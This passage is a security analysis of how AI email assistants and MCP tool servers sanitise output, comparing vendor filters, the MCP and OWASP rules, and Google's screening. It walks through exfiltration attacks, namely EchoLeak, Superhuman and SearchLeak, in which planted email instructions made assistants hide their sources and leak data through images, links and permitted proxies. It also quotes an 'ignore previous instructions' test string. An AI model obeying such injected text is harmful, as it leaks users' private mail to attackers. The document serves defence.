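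klodr's server avoids this particular gap by wrapping every tool response in a marker for untrusted output. Tools that label individual fields can easily miss some. gogcli, an open-source command-line program that agents can use for Gmail and other Google services, has an option for marking fetched text as untrusted. In version 0.38.3, OpenClaw (2026), the project that publishes it, had to extend the marking to the names of senders in Google Chat listings. A sender may be able to choose a display name as freely as the text of a message.

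gogcli also has a stricter option, which began as a proposal by urasmutlu (2026), in *feat(gmail): add --safe flag to get and thread get commands*. The proposed flag would convert HTML to text with a full parser, replace every web address with the words "url removed", and leave out the unsubscribe header, which can contain addresses too. The program's maintainer closed the proposal on 4 May 2026 after adding a stricter rewrite. The rewrite refuses to combine sanitising with the raw format. When it returns JSON, it also builds a new result from the cleaned content instead of deleting parts of the original, which makes it harder for a forgotten field to slip through.

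OpenClaw added a sanitising option, `--sanitize-content` (or `--safe`), in version 0.15.0. Its example for agents and scripts includes the option, but callers still have to turn it on. If programmers do keep defaults, an optional flag will protect few of them.

A safe default also gives less protection when a model can change it than when only a person can. In 2015 a programmer who wanted unsafe HTML had to write the header into a program, where a colleague could notice it. With Google's thread tool, the model can choose the format on each call, and an email claiming that the important details are only in the HTML version might persuade the model to request HTML. Microsoft's *Work IQ Mail reference (preview)* documents a similar option, `preferHtml`, in the company's own mail server for agents. The server's tool for reading a message also accepts extra HTTP headers, and the reference does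 not specify whether these may include the one that turns off Graph's filter.

### Zscaler's three stages

Zscaler's *Output Sanitization* describes a server built that way. Zscaler sells network security, and the server gives a model access to an organisation's security settings. Administrators type the names and descriptions of many settings themselves, and Zscaler's APIs return this text exactly as typed. An attacker who managed to edit a description could plant instructions in it, so the server passes every string value in every result through three stages:

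1. It removes invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces and the codes that reverse the direction of text. These can hide content from a person who reviews the setting, although the model still receives it.
2. It removes all HTML tags and comments, using a filter with an empty allowed list. It reduces a Markdown image to its description, so the image's address never reaches the model, and it rewrites a Markdown link as the link's wording followed by the visible address.
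3. It checks the label at the top of each block of code. Programmers use this label to name a language such as Python, but an attacker could write "system" there to make the block look like an official instruction. The server replaces suspicious labels with "text" and leaves the code itself alone.

The second stage helps even when the host's renderer is unsafe, because it removes script tags and images that load automatically, and lets readers see where links lead. But a chat program that turns bare addresses into links will make those addresses clickable again.

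The cleaning runs by default, and no command-line flag disables it. To turn it off, an operator has to set an environment variable, which Zscaler recommends only for temporary diagnosis. Because that variable is set outside the conversation, a model cannot switch off the cleaning by filling in an argument.

Zscaler presents the cleaning as an additional layer and lists its limits. A description that reads "ignore previous instructions" passes through unchanged, because Zscaler regards that as a problem for the model to handle. The cleaning does not cover text going into the tools, such as search terms, which the server validates separately. It also relies on Zscaler's APIs to return data in roughly the expected shape. The company has 46 tests for the cleaning code, some using known attack strings, but they can't show how well the code would withstand new attacks.

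Removing all markup suits descriptions of firewall rules, since nobody needs bold type in them. It would suit email less well, because email often depends on its formatting, and its links may be the reason someone wants to read it.

### A "sanitize" option that returns the original

Google's command-line program for Workspace uses "sanitize" for a different operation. According to Mintlify's documentation of the open-source version, the `--sanitize` option sends each Google API response to Model Armor, a Google Cloud service that looks for prompt injection, attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and personal information. None of the documented steps removes scripts or remote images.

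When Model Armor detects a threat, the default mode, "warn", prints a warning, adds the finding to the response and returns the full text, including the suspicious sentence. A second mode, "block", withholds the text and returns an error. If the call to Model Armor fails, for instance because the user lacks permission, the program prints a warning and carries on, and the documentation makes no exception for block mode.

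Warn mode is useful while a developer adjusts the screening, and Mintlify recommends block mode for agents in production. But an agent left in warn mode, the default, still receives the text that set off the warning. The added finding helps only if the host's developer has written code that acts on it, or if the model happens to take it into account. Google's official release of November 2026 may have different settings. Google's setup guide for the Gmail server also makes whoever connects the server responsible for screening prompts and responses.

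### What the word "sanitised" promises

A host's developer who reads that a tool sanitises its output may decide to leave out the encoder. The word covers very different results:

| Option | On by default | Script tags in an HTML body or text field | A sentence giving the model orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Outlook filter | Yes | Removed | Kept |
| OpenClaw's `--sanitize-content` | No | Removed | Kept |
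| Zscaler's three stages | Yes | Removed | Kept |
| Workspace `--sanitize`, warn mode (Mintlify) | No | Kept | Kept, with a warning if detected |
| Workspace `--sanitize`, block mode (Mintlify) | No | Kept unless the screening blocks the whole response | Whole response withheld if detected |

A developer could point to any of these rows as a way of following MCP's rule that servers must sanitise their outputs.

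Even a tool that returns only text can pass on something dangerous if the host renders that text as HTML. The sender of an email writes the plain text version as well as the HTML, and can type a script tag there, as people do when they discuss programming. A tool that returns this version unchanged will include the tag. Converting HTML to text can also turn an escaped tag into a real one. A message containing `&lt;b&gt;` displays as `<b>`, so a faithful conversion produces those three characters, which become markup if the host inserts them into a page without encoding them.

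Tool developers can reduce this misunderstanding by naming the operation, for example "HTML tags removed" or "links removed". Microsoft's header is a good model because its name marks the original as unsafe without implying that everything else is safe.

The tool's developer does not know where the output will be rendered, which is a strong objection to encoding it in the tool. It is a much weaker objection to removing scripts there, because hardly any destination needs a script from a stranger's email. Removing scripts still leaves risks that depend on the destination. For example, a tool that strips HTML from message bodies will not stop a spreadsheet from running a subject line that begins with an equals sign as a formula.

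### Lost formatting and exposed mail

Removing markup can change what a message means. A colleague may answer questions by typing in red between the lines of the original email, and in plain text the answers run into the questions. A price list may show the old price crossed out, and without the line the reader sees two prices. Even a filter that keeps most HTML can remove something harmless that a developer wanted. In *Graph Mail api*, a post on Microsoft's question forum, elias (2022) reported that Outlook deleted custom data attributes from drafts created through Graph. Programmers use these attributes to attach information to parts of a page. The 2015 filter applies to reading messages rather than writing them, but any filter with a short allowed list can cause the same kind of loss.

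The loss need not be permanent, because the tool cleans a copy and the mail store keeps the original. The tool can return text first and offer the formatted version on request. But the loss is permanent if a host stores only the cleaned copy and its operators later want to find out what an attacker sent.

ControlPlane Labs' *Does This Look Sensitive to You?* raises a different objection to remote screening. Model Armor must read a message in full to judge it, so an organisation worried about leaks has to start by sending its private mail to another service. Google already holds the messages in Gmail, but ControlPlane Labs replies that another service still brings its own access logs and retention policies. It adds that Google also markets Model Armor to customers of other clouds, whose data Google might not otherwise receive. The article acknowledges that the screening is optional.

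This objection does not apply to markup filtering, which can run inside the tool server, as Zscaler's does. ControlPlane Labs proposes screening text locally as well, using a program with fixed patterns to remove known injection phrases, web addresses and email addresses before the model reads the text. It claims the agent would lose nothing it needed, but this seems too optimistic. The customer may want the tracking link, and a colleague may email a new address for invoices. Like any list of forbidden phrases, fixed patterns also miss attacks that are worded differently.

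The article's other proposal, to separate the tools that read from the tools that act, is more promising. The tool for sending email would accept a recipient only from structured fields such as a message's headers, never from its body. An attacker could then no longer use an injected sentence to choose an arbitrary recipient. But the attacker's address may be in the "From" header, so a reply could still send them data.

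### An investigator who needs the original

Suppose an employee reports a suspicious email and a security investigator asks an assistant to help examine it. The investigator needs what the safe tools remove: the script, the hidden text, the real address behind each link, and the headers that record which servers handled the message. gogcli's sanitised output would replace the URL, the most important clue, with "url removed". If the message had only an HTML body, *claudette* would return a placeholder instead of the body.

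The ordinary mail APIs are more useful to the investigator. In Outlook, the header introduced in 2015 makes the API return the HTML body unfiltered. Another request returns the message in MIME, the format in which email is sent, and Microsoft's example response begins with the lines that each server added in transit. Gmail's raw format also contains the entire message. Google's tool server is more limited. Its thread tool can return the HTML, but it doesn't offer the format that would fill the field for the raw original in Google's description of a message.

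A tool can therefore be safe by default and still useful to an investigator if it offers a separate, deliberate way to obtain the original. The investigator's employer should decide who may use this option, because a model with access to it might follow a phishing email's instructions to request originals. The investigator's application then has to display the original as encoded text, since the tool has not sanitised it. A model that reads the original is exposed to any instructions inside, so the application would do better to extract the headers and link addresses with ordinary code first.

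From February 2027, the investigator's options in Gmail will also depend on who built the assistant. The employer's internal agent may continue to use the ordinary API and its raw format. Google's policy directs an outside security firm's agent to Google's tool servers or the command-line program that calls them, so that agent can examine the complete original only if Google offers a format there that includes it.

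## What protocols and security standards require of each party

Google can set conditions for outside agents that read Gmail because it owns the service. Most tools and host applications have no common owner, so their developers need shared rules from elsewhere. The MCP specification is the closest thing to a common set of rules for tool servers. OWASP's guidance also covers applications that never call a tool. The two documents assign the main responsibility for sanitising content to different parties.

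### The security list in MCP

The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, lists security duties at the end of its page on tools, and the working draft on the official site has the same list. Servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit how often a client can call them, and "sanitize tool outputs". Clients, the parts of the host that connect to servers, SHOULD protect the user from unwanted calls by asking for confirmation of sensitive operations and showing what the host is about to send to a tool. They SHOULD also validate results before passing them to the model. The other three recommendations for clients concern schemas, time limits and logs.

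The capitalised words MUST and SHOULD have fixed meanings in technical standards. A server that ignores a MUST does not conform to the specification. A developer may have a good reason to skip a measure marked SHOULD, but ought to understand the consequences first. MCP therefore gives the stricter duty to the server, which receives no information about where its output will appear. The host's developer, who has normally chosen the renderer, can skip the check on results and still conform.

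The page does not define "sanitize", so nobody can test whether a server sanitises its output without first deciding what the output should not contain. The other duties on servers are also brief. For example, the page does not say how many calls per minute a server should allow, but a tester can still send a thousand calls and see whether the server starts refusing them.

Companies have decided this differently. Zscaler's server removes HTML and invisible characters but leaves the model to handle sentences that give it orders. *How we defend MCP tool outputs from prompt injection*, by the security company Arcjet, cites the same MCP rule when discussing such sentences. Arcjet's software blocks suspicious web requests and reports on them. The article considers a summary that would name the blocked path and quote the offending header, both of which the attacker chose. An attacker could put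 an instruction in the path, and the model would read it inside a sentence Arcjet wrote. Arcjet already cleans these values before storing them, but points out that correct encoding does not solve prompt injection.

The rule does not specify a destination either. Some labels in an MCP result could help. Images and embedded files carry a MIME type, which identifies their format, but ordinary text results in the page's examples do not, so the host cannot tell whether `<b>` is formatting or part of a conversation about HTML. The server can also mark content as intended for the user, the assistant or both, but "user" could still mean a reader in a browser, a terminal or a PDF. The page describes no field for recording what cleaning the server has done, so the host cannot tell from the labels whether a result has been cleaned.

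A server can also sanitise one copy of the content but not the other. According to Model Context Protocol, a tool that returns structured data should also return it as text so that older clients can read it. If the developer filters only the structured fields, any script remains in the text. The host may also miss it, because its duty to check results against a schema applies to the structured copy.

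The list has a rule about showing users a tool's inputs, but none about showing them its outputs. The host's duty to validate results ends when the model receives them, and nothing in the list covers the model's answer. The list also doesn't cover the birthday page, which never passes through a tool. An extension called MCP Apps has separate display rules for interactive HTML. The rule about inputs creates a display problem that the list does not mention. If the model drafts an email and the host asks the user to approve it, the confirmation box must also render the draft safely.

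Elsewhere on the same page, MCP sets a more exact rule. A server may specify parameters for the client to copy into HTTP headers, the lines that accompany a web request. The server chooses part of each header's name, and that part must not contain control characters, including the two that end a line. Clients that send requests over HTTP must leave out any tool that breaks this rule. The rule specifies where the text is going, which characters are forbidden, who has to check and what happens if the check fails, whereas "Sanitize tool outputs" identifies only who has to act.

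### The same wording since June 2025

Model Context Protocol (2025) already gave servers the same four duties in its 18 June 2025 version, and told clients to validate results before the model reads them. Its 25 November version repeated both rules word for word.

The text around them did change. The November version advised clients to pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it could correct its mistakes. But an error message often repeats the input that caused it, so a stranger's text can reach the model this way too. These errors arrive as tool results, so the duty to sanitise presumably covers them. In July 2026 the protocol's maintainers added to the list itself a line about `$ref`, which lets one schema refer to a definition stored elsewhere. This made the rules on validation more precise, but the maintainers left "sanitize" as it was.

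It is reasonable to let each server choose its own sanitisation method, because MCP tools return weather reports, source code, firewall settings and email, and no single filter suits them all. A server that removed every HTML tag, for example, would be useless to a web developer who asks an assistant to correct a page. But this variety is no reason to excuse the server from telling the host which method it chose.

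A separate page, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), complements the specification's rules on authorisation, which govern who may use a server and with what permissions. Its stated audience is mainly developers of authorisation systems, server operators and security professionals. This does not obviously include a programmer deciding how to display a tool's result in a chat window.

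### Does MCP have any binding security rules?

Syed (2026) is harsher in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, stating that the MCP specification "does not define normative security requirements". A normative requirement is one that software must meet to conform. Syed's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

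Taken literally, the statement was wrong when Syed published it in June 2026, because the November 2025 version of the specification already had the list of MUSTs. It makes more sense as a complaint that the rules are too vague to enforce. That complaint is fair for sanitising but not for the whole specification, since the later rule on header names is as easy to test as anything Syed proposes.

Syed's rules are most precise about tools that fetch web addresses. A server must check the IP address behind a domain name at the moment it connects. An earlier check isn't enough, because an attacker who controls the name can point it at a harmless public machine during the check and at an internal one afterwards. If the server follows a redirect, it must check the new address too. The case for filtering in the renderer rests on the same reasoning, that content should be checked at the point of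 use. Syed's scanner tests the rule by asking a server to fetch a forbidden address and recording whether the server can reach it, although so far Syed has reported results only for purpose-built test programs.

The draft is much weaker on outputs. It lists as a vulnerability that some tools return outside content to the model without sanitising it, but none of its rules for developers cover output. A tool developer could therefore follow every rule in the draft and still return a stranger's email unsanitised. The closest guidance is for operators, the organisations that deploy the servers, who are advised to assume that any server handling outside content is exposed to prompt injection and to limit what it can do. The draft also considers only the danger to the model and does not discuss scripts that reach a screen.

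The MUST requirements in Syed's draft are not binding, since the draft is meant only to be informational and has a stated expiry date of 3 December 2026. MCP's rule is vaguer, but it applies to every server whose developer claims to follow the protocol.

Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) analyses the June 2025 version of MCP and the revision that followed. It separates older security threats that AI and MCP make worse from threats that are new, and proposes defences for each. A script in an email would fall into the first group, and a hidden instruction to the model into the second. This arrangement suits a security team working through a list of risks, but a tool developer who wants to know where their job ends and the host's begins has to work that out threat by threat. The paper also reports critical vulnerabilities and data leaks in systems that already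 use MCP, so unclear duties could already have had practical consequences.

### OWASP's duty to clean before passing on

OWASP's 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models describes improper output handling as a failure to validate, sanitise and handle a model's output before it goes to other components. The duty therefore falls on whoever wrote the code that passes the output on. In an email assistant, this is normally the host's developer. But if a tool server uses its own model to summarise messages before returning them, the server's developer has the same duty.

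OWASP also matches its measures to the content's destination, which MCP's list does not do. It recommends HTML encoding for web pages and parameterised queries for databases. Parameterised queries send the command and the data separately, so that data cannot become part of the command. OWASP also recommends a strict CSP for pages that show model-generated content, and logging to detect attempted attacks.

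In one OWASP example, a model writes email templates for a marketing campaign, an attacker gets a script into them, and the script runs in some recipients' mail programs. OWASP describes these programs as vulnerable, so their developers have also made a mistake, but it directs its advice at the application that sent the messages. On this view, an application has to clean what it sends even if the receiving program should clean it too.

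OWASP is less consistent in another example, in which an attacker's prompt makes a model produce a script, the application fails to sanitise it, and the script runs in the victim's browser. OWASP attributes this attack to "insufficient validation of prompts". Checking prompts would be a poor remedy, as the disguised script in the DeepSeek case showed.

According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), the 2026 edition of the OWASP list separates input checks from unsafe use of output more clearly. Checking what goes into a model now falls under prompt injection, unsafe use of what comes out falls under improper output handling, and answers that are merely wrong fall under misinformation. Respan, which sells security testing for AI agents, adds that the output entry now includes insecure code written by assistants.

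Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports two further additions. The first is text shown in terminals and programming tools, where invisible control codes can change colours or move the cursor to disguise a dangerous command as another. HTML encoding leaves these codes intact because they contain no angle brackets. The second is any renderer that automatically fetches an outside resource mentioned in the model's output, which covers the image that carries a customer's address to a stranger's server. The 2025 edition linked to an account of such an attack on ChatGPT and described a similar leak in an example, but its specific advice was mostly about code that runs. A host's developer who followed that advice on encoding and scripts could easily have left remote images switched on.

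None of this is compulsory. Respan points out that OWASP is neither a regulator nor a standards body, although auditors and corporate buyers often treat its lists as a minimum. A buyer who does so should name the edition, because "LLM05" meant improper output handling in the 2025 list and means data and model poisoning in the 2026 list. A contract that cites only the number may require protection against the wrong risk. For a while it was also hard to tell which edition was current. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) appeared on a resource page dated 3 August, but the list's main page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest when Eric (2026) last checked it on 12 August for *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*.

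### From second place to tenth

Improper output handling, then called "insecure output handling", was second on OWASP's list in 2023. It fell to fifth in the 2025 edition and to tenth, the last place, in 2026, when all five entries that had been below it moved above it. Because of how OWASP made the ranking, this fall is not evidence that the problem is nearly solved.

Earlier editions ranked the risks by a vote among practitioners. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incidents, mostly from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to categorise. The vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) quotes Steve Wilson, the list's founder, describing the change as a test of the community's expertise against real incidents.

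Respan explains that the incident record carries a quarter of the weight, which is enough to move an entry somewhat when the record and the vote disagree sharply, but too little to reorder the list by itself. So the voters probably placed output handling fairly low too. Invicti says that the risks ranked above output handling became more urgent and that the risk from output handling did not shrink. This is plausible, because a rank only compares risks with one another, but Invicti gives no count of output-handling incidents that would confirm it.

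A low incident count might not mean that output-handling flaws have become rarer. By number of incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, but OWASP kept it first. It attributed the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work so hard against prompt injection that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. The same could be true of output handling, since web developers have been encoding untrusted text for decades, or the flaws could in fact be rarer.

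Incidents can also be hard to categorise. Suppose a planted email makes an assistant write an image address that contains the customer's order number, and the host displays the image. An analyst who has to choose one category could file this under prompt injection, because the email planted an instruction; under data disclosure, because the order number leaked; or under output handling, because the host loaded an address it should have blocked. If analysts tend to file such cases by how the attack began, output handling failures will look rarer than they are.

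A general ranking is also a poor guide to the risk in any particular product. An assistant that displays its answers as HTML can be vulnerable to cross-site scripting wherever the risk ranks, while one that shows only encoded text in its own window has largely dealt with that danger. The 2026 entry's wider scope matters more to the division of duties than its lower rank, because the entry is now also meant for developers of terminals, programming tools and displays that load content automatically.

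OWASP now limits this list to models that work as a component of an application, and has a separate list, announced in December 2025, for models that act through tools. When an email assistant shows a summary on the screen, the first list applies most directly. When the assistant sends a reply, its developer also needs the second.

### Google's screening requirement

Google's setup guide for its Gmail server makes whoever connects the server responsible for screening prompts and responses for injection. Most of OWASP's advice on output addresses a different danger.

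An organisation can also screen every response without stopping any of them. If it uses Google's open-source command-line program and leaves screening in warn mode, the default, it could truthfully report that it screens all its Gmail traffic while its agent still reads every suspicious message. A screening requirement would have an effect only if it also required some action both when the screen finds a threat and when the screening service fails to respond.

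The duty may also fall on someone who cannot carry it out. Suppose a small firm buys an assistant and connects it to Gmail. The email travels from Google's server to the model through code that the assistant's developer wrote. The firm can inspect the email on the way only if the developer offers a screening setting or the firm can route the traffic through its own program.

Whether Google's arrangement is compatible with MCP depends on the meaning of "sanitize", which MCP does not define. If the word refers to markup, Google's server partly meets the rule by returning plain text by default, and screening for injected instructions is an extra duty for its customers. If the word includes that screening, as Arcjet's article suggests, MCP requires the server to do it, and Google has passed it to its customers.

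### The documents side by side

The table below compares these rules with Jenkins and Newman's internet standard for mail programs, which is older than the assistants but addresses display directly. The table has no column for the model's developer because none of the duties described here apply to the developer.

| Document | Tool server | Host application | Deployer | Gap or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
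| Model Context Protocol, tools page of July 2026 | Must sanitise outputs | Should validate results before the model reads them | No separate duty in the security list | Gap: no definition of sanitising, no destination, no rule in the list for displaying results |
| Syed's draft | Must distrust the inputs it receives and check web addresses when connecting | No separate duty | Should assume exposure to injection and limit what servers can do | Gap: names unsanitised output as a flaw but sets no rule for it. Conflict: denies that MCP has binding security rules |
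| Jenkins and Newman's mail standard | No duty in the advice on display | The mail program should weigh the risks of showing HTML | No duty in the advice on display | Gap: covers email only, not answers that a model writes from it |
| OWASP, 2025 edition | Same duty as the host if it passes on a model's output | Should validate, filter or encode output for its destination | No separate duty | Conflict: one example blames the prompt for a failure to clean the output |
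| OWASP, 2026 edition, as Invicti and Respan describe it | Same duty as the host if it passes on a model's output | As in 2025, with terminals and self-loading resources added | No separate duty described | Gap: an assistant that also acts through tools needs a second list |
| Google's setup guide for Gmail | Leaves screening to the party that connects | Screens prompts and responses, if its developer connects the server | Screens prompts and responses, if it connects the server | Gap: screening does not remove scripts. Conflict: MCP gives this duty to the server if "sanitize" includes screening |

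## When the model itself writes the dangerous link or image

An assistant may still send private data to an attacker even if the tool server sanitises everything it returns and the host removes every script from the assistant's answers. Suppose an attacker sends a customer a plain-text email that asks whoever summarises the inbox to include an image from a certain web address, with the customer's latest order number added to the end of the address. The tool server finds no markup to remove. The model writes the image in Markdown, and when the browser loads it, the browser sends the order number to the attacker's server.

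This case complicates both sides of the argument. The tool's developer chose plain text, the safest format, but could not have removed the dangerous address because it did not exist until the model wrote it. The host's developer does receive the address, but a markup filter that permits images will let it through. The host can still prevent the leak by controlling which addresses the browser contacts, which is a separate task from removing scripts.

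In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls reporting the attack to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft stopped its Bing chatbot from loading such images that May, and OpenAI added a first check to ChatGPT in December. An assistant is at risk when it can access private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An email assistant needs the first two to do its job. Most defences therefore try to close the outward channel, which Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* calls the only part that developers can realistically control.

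### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how an outsider could steal company data by sending an employee one email, without the employee clicking on anything. The email was long and divided into sections disguised as guides to subjects such as leave and staff training, so Copilot was likely to retrieve part of it when the employee asked about one of them. Hidden instructions in the email directed Copilot to find the most sensitive information in the conversation and put it in a web address.

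Copilot had four safeguards that might have stopped or exposed the attack:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep instructions in emails away from the model | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Removal of links and images | Delete outside addresses from the answer | The filter missed a Markdown notation that puts the address on a separate line |
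| Content Security Policy | Stop the browser from loading images from unlisted sites | The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it |
| References to sources | Show the user which documents the answer drew on | The email said that nobody should refer to it, and the model complied |

The researchers first bypassed the CSP through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but the victim had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. They then used the Teams service, which required no action from the victim. The browser contacted only a Microsoft address, as the CSP required, and Microsoft's server passed the data to the attacker.

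Like many HTML filters, the link filter did not recognise every notation that the renderer accepted. If it had run after the conversion to HTML, it would have received both notations in the same form.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and Ravia believes no setting available to their administrators could have prevented the attack. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. Ravia identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4, but the fix came from Microsoft, which controlled the filter, the policy and the Teams service.

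Microsoft also controlled the mail store and the search that retrieved the email, so it could also intervene before the email reached the model. Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot now strips embedded images and links in the overlooked notation from outside content. This makes an attack harder, but a sender can still describe an address in ordinary words for the model to assemble.

### Superhuman and the Google form

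A similar flaw in Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, became public in January 2026. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes how a user asked for a summary of recent mail, which included an unopened message containing an attacker's instructions. PromptArmor had hidden the instructions in white text on a white background but notes that the attack would have worked even if they had been visible.

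Superhuman's CSP allowed images from `docs.google.com`, which also hosts Google Forms. The creator of a form can prepare a link that submits an answer as soon as someone opens it. The attacker's email presented such a form as a way to give feedback on the search results. The model filled the link with text from the user's other emails and wrote it as a Markdown image. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form, and the attacker could read the answers. The researchers obtained the full contents of several sensitive emails in one response and parts of more than 40 emails in another.

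Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, traces the flaw to the CSP rule. That makes it the host developer's mistake, since Google's form worked as intended. But PromptArmor also found a leak in Superhuman that did not involve the renderer. The assistant could open web pages to answer questions, so an attacker could make it request an address containing private data. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes the same gap in Google's assistant, where the protections against image leaks did not cover the browsing tool. In both cases, the check had to be in the code that made the request.

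PromptArmor reported the first flaws to Superhuman on the evening of Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman replied the same day, disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and released a first fix on Tuesday. It extended the fixes to other parts of its products on 18 December and fixed further flaws in January, a day before publication. PromptArmor considers this one of the best responses it has seen to an AI vulnerability. Other companies have been slower to accept the problem as theirs. According to the news site Breached.Company, Notion closed a report about its assistant as "Not Applicable" in December 2025 and fixed the flaw after the details became public.

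### Blocking images and removing links

In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, published two months after the EchoLeak repair, Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic from deterministic defences. A probabilistic defence, such as a classifier, makes an attack less likely to succeed, while a deterministic one guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, and says it used them to block image leaks after a report from Rehberger, and later to block certain untrusted links. But the guarantee covers only the cases the rule describes. The link filter that EchoLeak bypassed was also deterministic, and it failed every time on the notation its developers had overlooked.

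The simplest rule is never to load outside images. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) says that Gemini's Markdown sanitiser recognises these images and does not display them, so EchoLeak did not apply to Gemini. However, the security company Checkmarx reports leaking data from Gemini through Markdown images. The two accounts may concern different versions or parts of the product. Under this rule, users lose pictures from other websites, but a host can still show images it stores itself. The rule also has to cover everything else a browser loads automatically. For example, Rehberger got data out of Copilot through a font in a preview of HTML that the model had written.

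Sanitising an answer only after it is complete can be too late. *SearchLeak* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes a flaw in Copilot's search for businesses. The attack began when the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own site. Copilot displayed its answer while the model was still writing it. A safeguard turned any HTML into harmless text, but only once the answer was finished, and by then the browser had already requested the image. Bing was on the list of permitted sites, and its image search fetched the attacker's address. Varonis advises developers to sanitise content as they render it.

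Microsoft fixed this flaw on its servers too. Varonis had demonstrated the attack but had not seen anyone use it (The Hacker News, 2026). Microsoft's official record of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), classifies the flaw as command injection, which describes how the attack began but not the late filter.

Clickable links need a separate rule. Google checks addresses with Safe Browsing, its service for detecting harmful websites, and replaces suspicious ones in Gemini's answers with the words "suspicious link removed". Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, adds that staff can change these rules centrally, which is faster than retraining a model. However, an attacker can evade the check by registering a new site with no history of harm. When researchers found a similar leak in Amazon's business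 assistant, Amazon Q, the company took a stricter approach and stopped turning addresses into links, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). This is inconvenient for a customer who wants to track a parcel.

### Lists of permitted sites

In all three attacks that got past a CSP, the browser contacted only permitted sites. The policies worked as written, but those sites would forward or store a stranger's data. Some entries were also very broad. Copilot's list permitted every SharePoint address, and an attacker can become a SharePoint customer. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first address can miss the real destination.

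A CSP also applies to a single web page, while an assistant may appear on many. Rehberger found that Copilot's policy differed between its own chat page and the online versions of Excel and SharePoint. Some allowlists included test servers, and some entries contained what looked like employees' user names. If a company embeds another company's assistant in its website, the assistant's developer may rely on a policy that the website's developer never wrote. Rehberger argues that the two developers need to agree explicitly on who prevents data leaks.

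An image proxy, like the server through which Open-Xchange can route pictures, blocks an automatic image leak only if it refuses unfamiliar addresses. Reddy and Gujral list a proxy among the measures that would block such a leak, but one that accepts unfamiliar addresses still delivers the order number, which is part of the address it requests. The Teams service acted as this kind of proxy in EchoLeak.

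OpenAI checks the complete address instead of just the site. It runs a crawler, a program that records public web pages and has no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address. The address of an ordinary news photograph can pass, but the crawler will almost certainly not have recorded an address that the model has just extended with an order number. If an address fails the check, ChatGPT looks for another source or the user sees a warning.

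Small amounts of data can still leak despite this check, as OpenAI acknowledges. An attacker could publish 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, and wait for the crawler to find them. The model could then spell out a secret by loading the page for each character in turn, using only public addresses. Rehberger suggests refusing to load the same address twice in a session, which would make spelling harder. An attacker could partly overcome this with a larger set of pages. With 1,000 pages, each standing for three digits, two requests could send a six-digit login code.

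The check also protects users only where developers have installed it. OpenAI's earlier version was missing from its macOS and iOS apps, and Rehberger warns that some of the company's own developers may not know about the new one.

### Asking the user before a click

When an address fails OpenAI's check, the user may see a warning that shows it in full and notes that it could include information from the conversation. A careful reader might notice an order number there, but an attacker can have the model encode the data to look like the random-looking characters in many ordinary links. The data can also be invisible. *Trust No AI* describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which an email led the assistant to collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link, using characters that the screen did not show. Microsoft fixed it that July. OpenAI also points out that frequent warnings lead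 people to click through them without thinking.

Slack and Telegram can show a preview of a linked page, which they request as soon as the message arrives, so there is no time to ask the user first. In a separate article, PromptArmor shows that an assistant that answers through such a program can leak data without a click. Willison (2024) passes on Rehberger's advice that an application posting to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages. Slack displays the answer, but the assistant's developer knows that a model wrote the link and can prevent the request.

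A host can also base its decision on what the model has read. It could record, for example, that a conversation contains a stranger's email and private company files, and then refuse to display any outside link or image. Researchers call this information-flow control, and Microsoft's FIDES is a version designed for AI agents. The host doesn't need to recognise a suspicious address to apply such a rule. The rule would also block outside links and images in much of an email assistant's work, since summarising an inbox usually means reading strangers' messages alongside private ones.

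### What the model's developer can contribute

The model's developer can train it to recognise and refuse the attacker's request, which can stop leaks that the host's filter would miss. When the model composes the address, its input contains both the request and the private data, whereas the filter can check only the finished address, which may be encoded. But the developer cannot simply train the model never to write an image address, because someone making a birthday page may need one.

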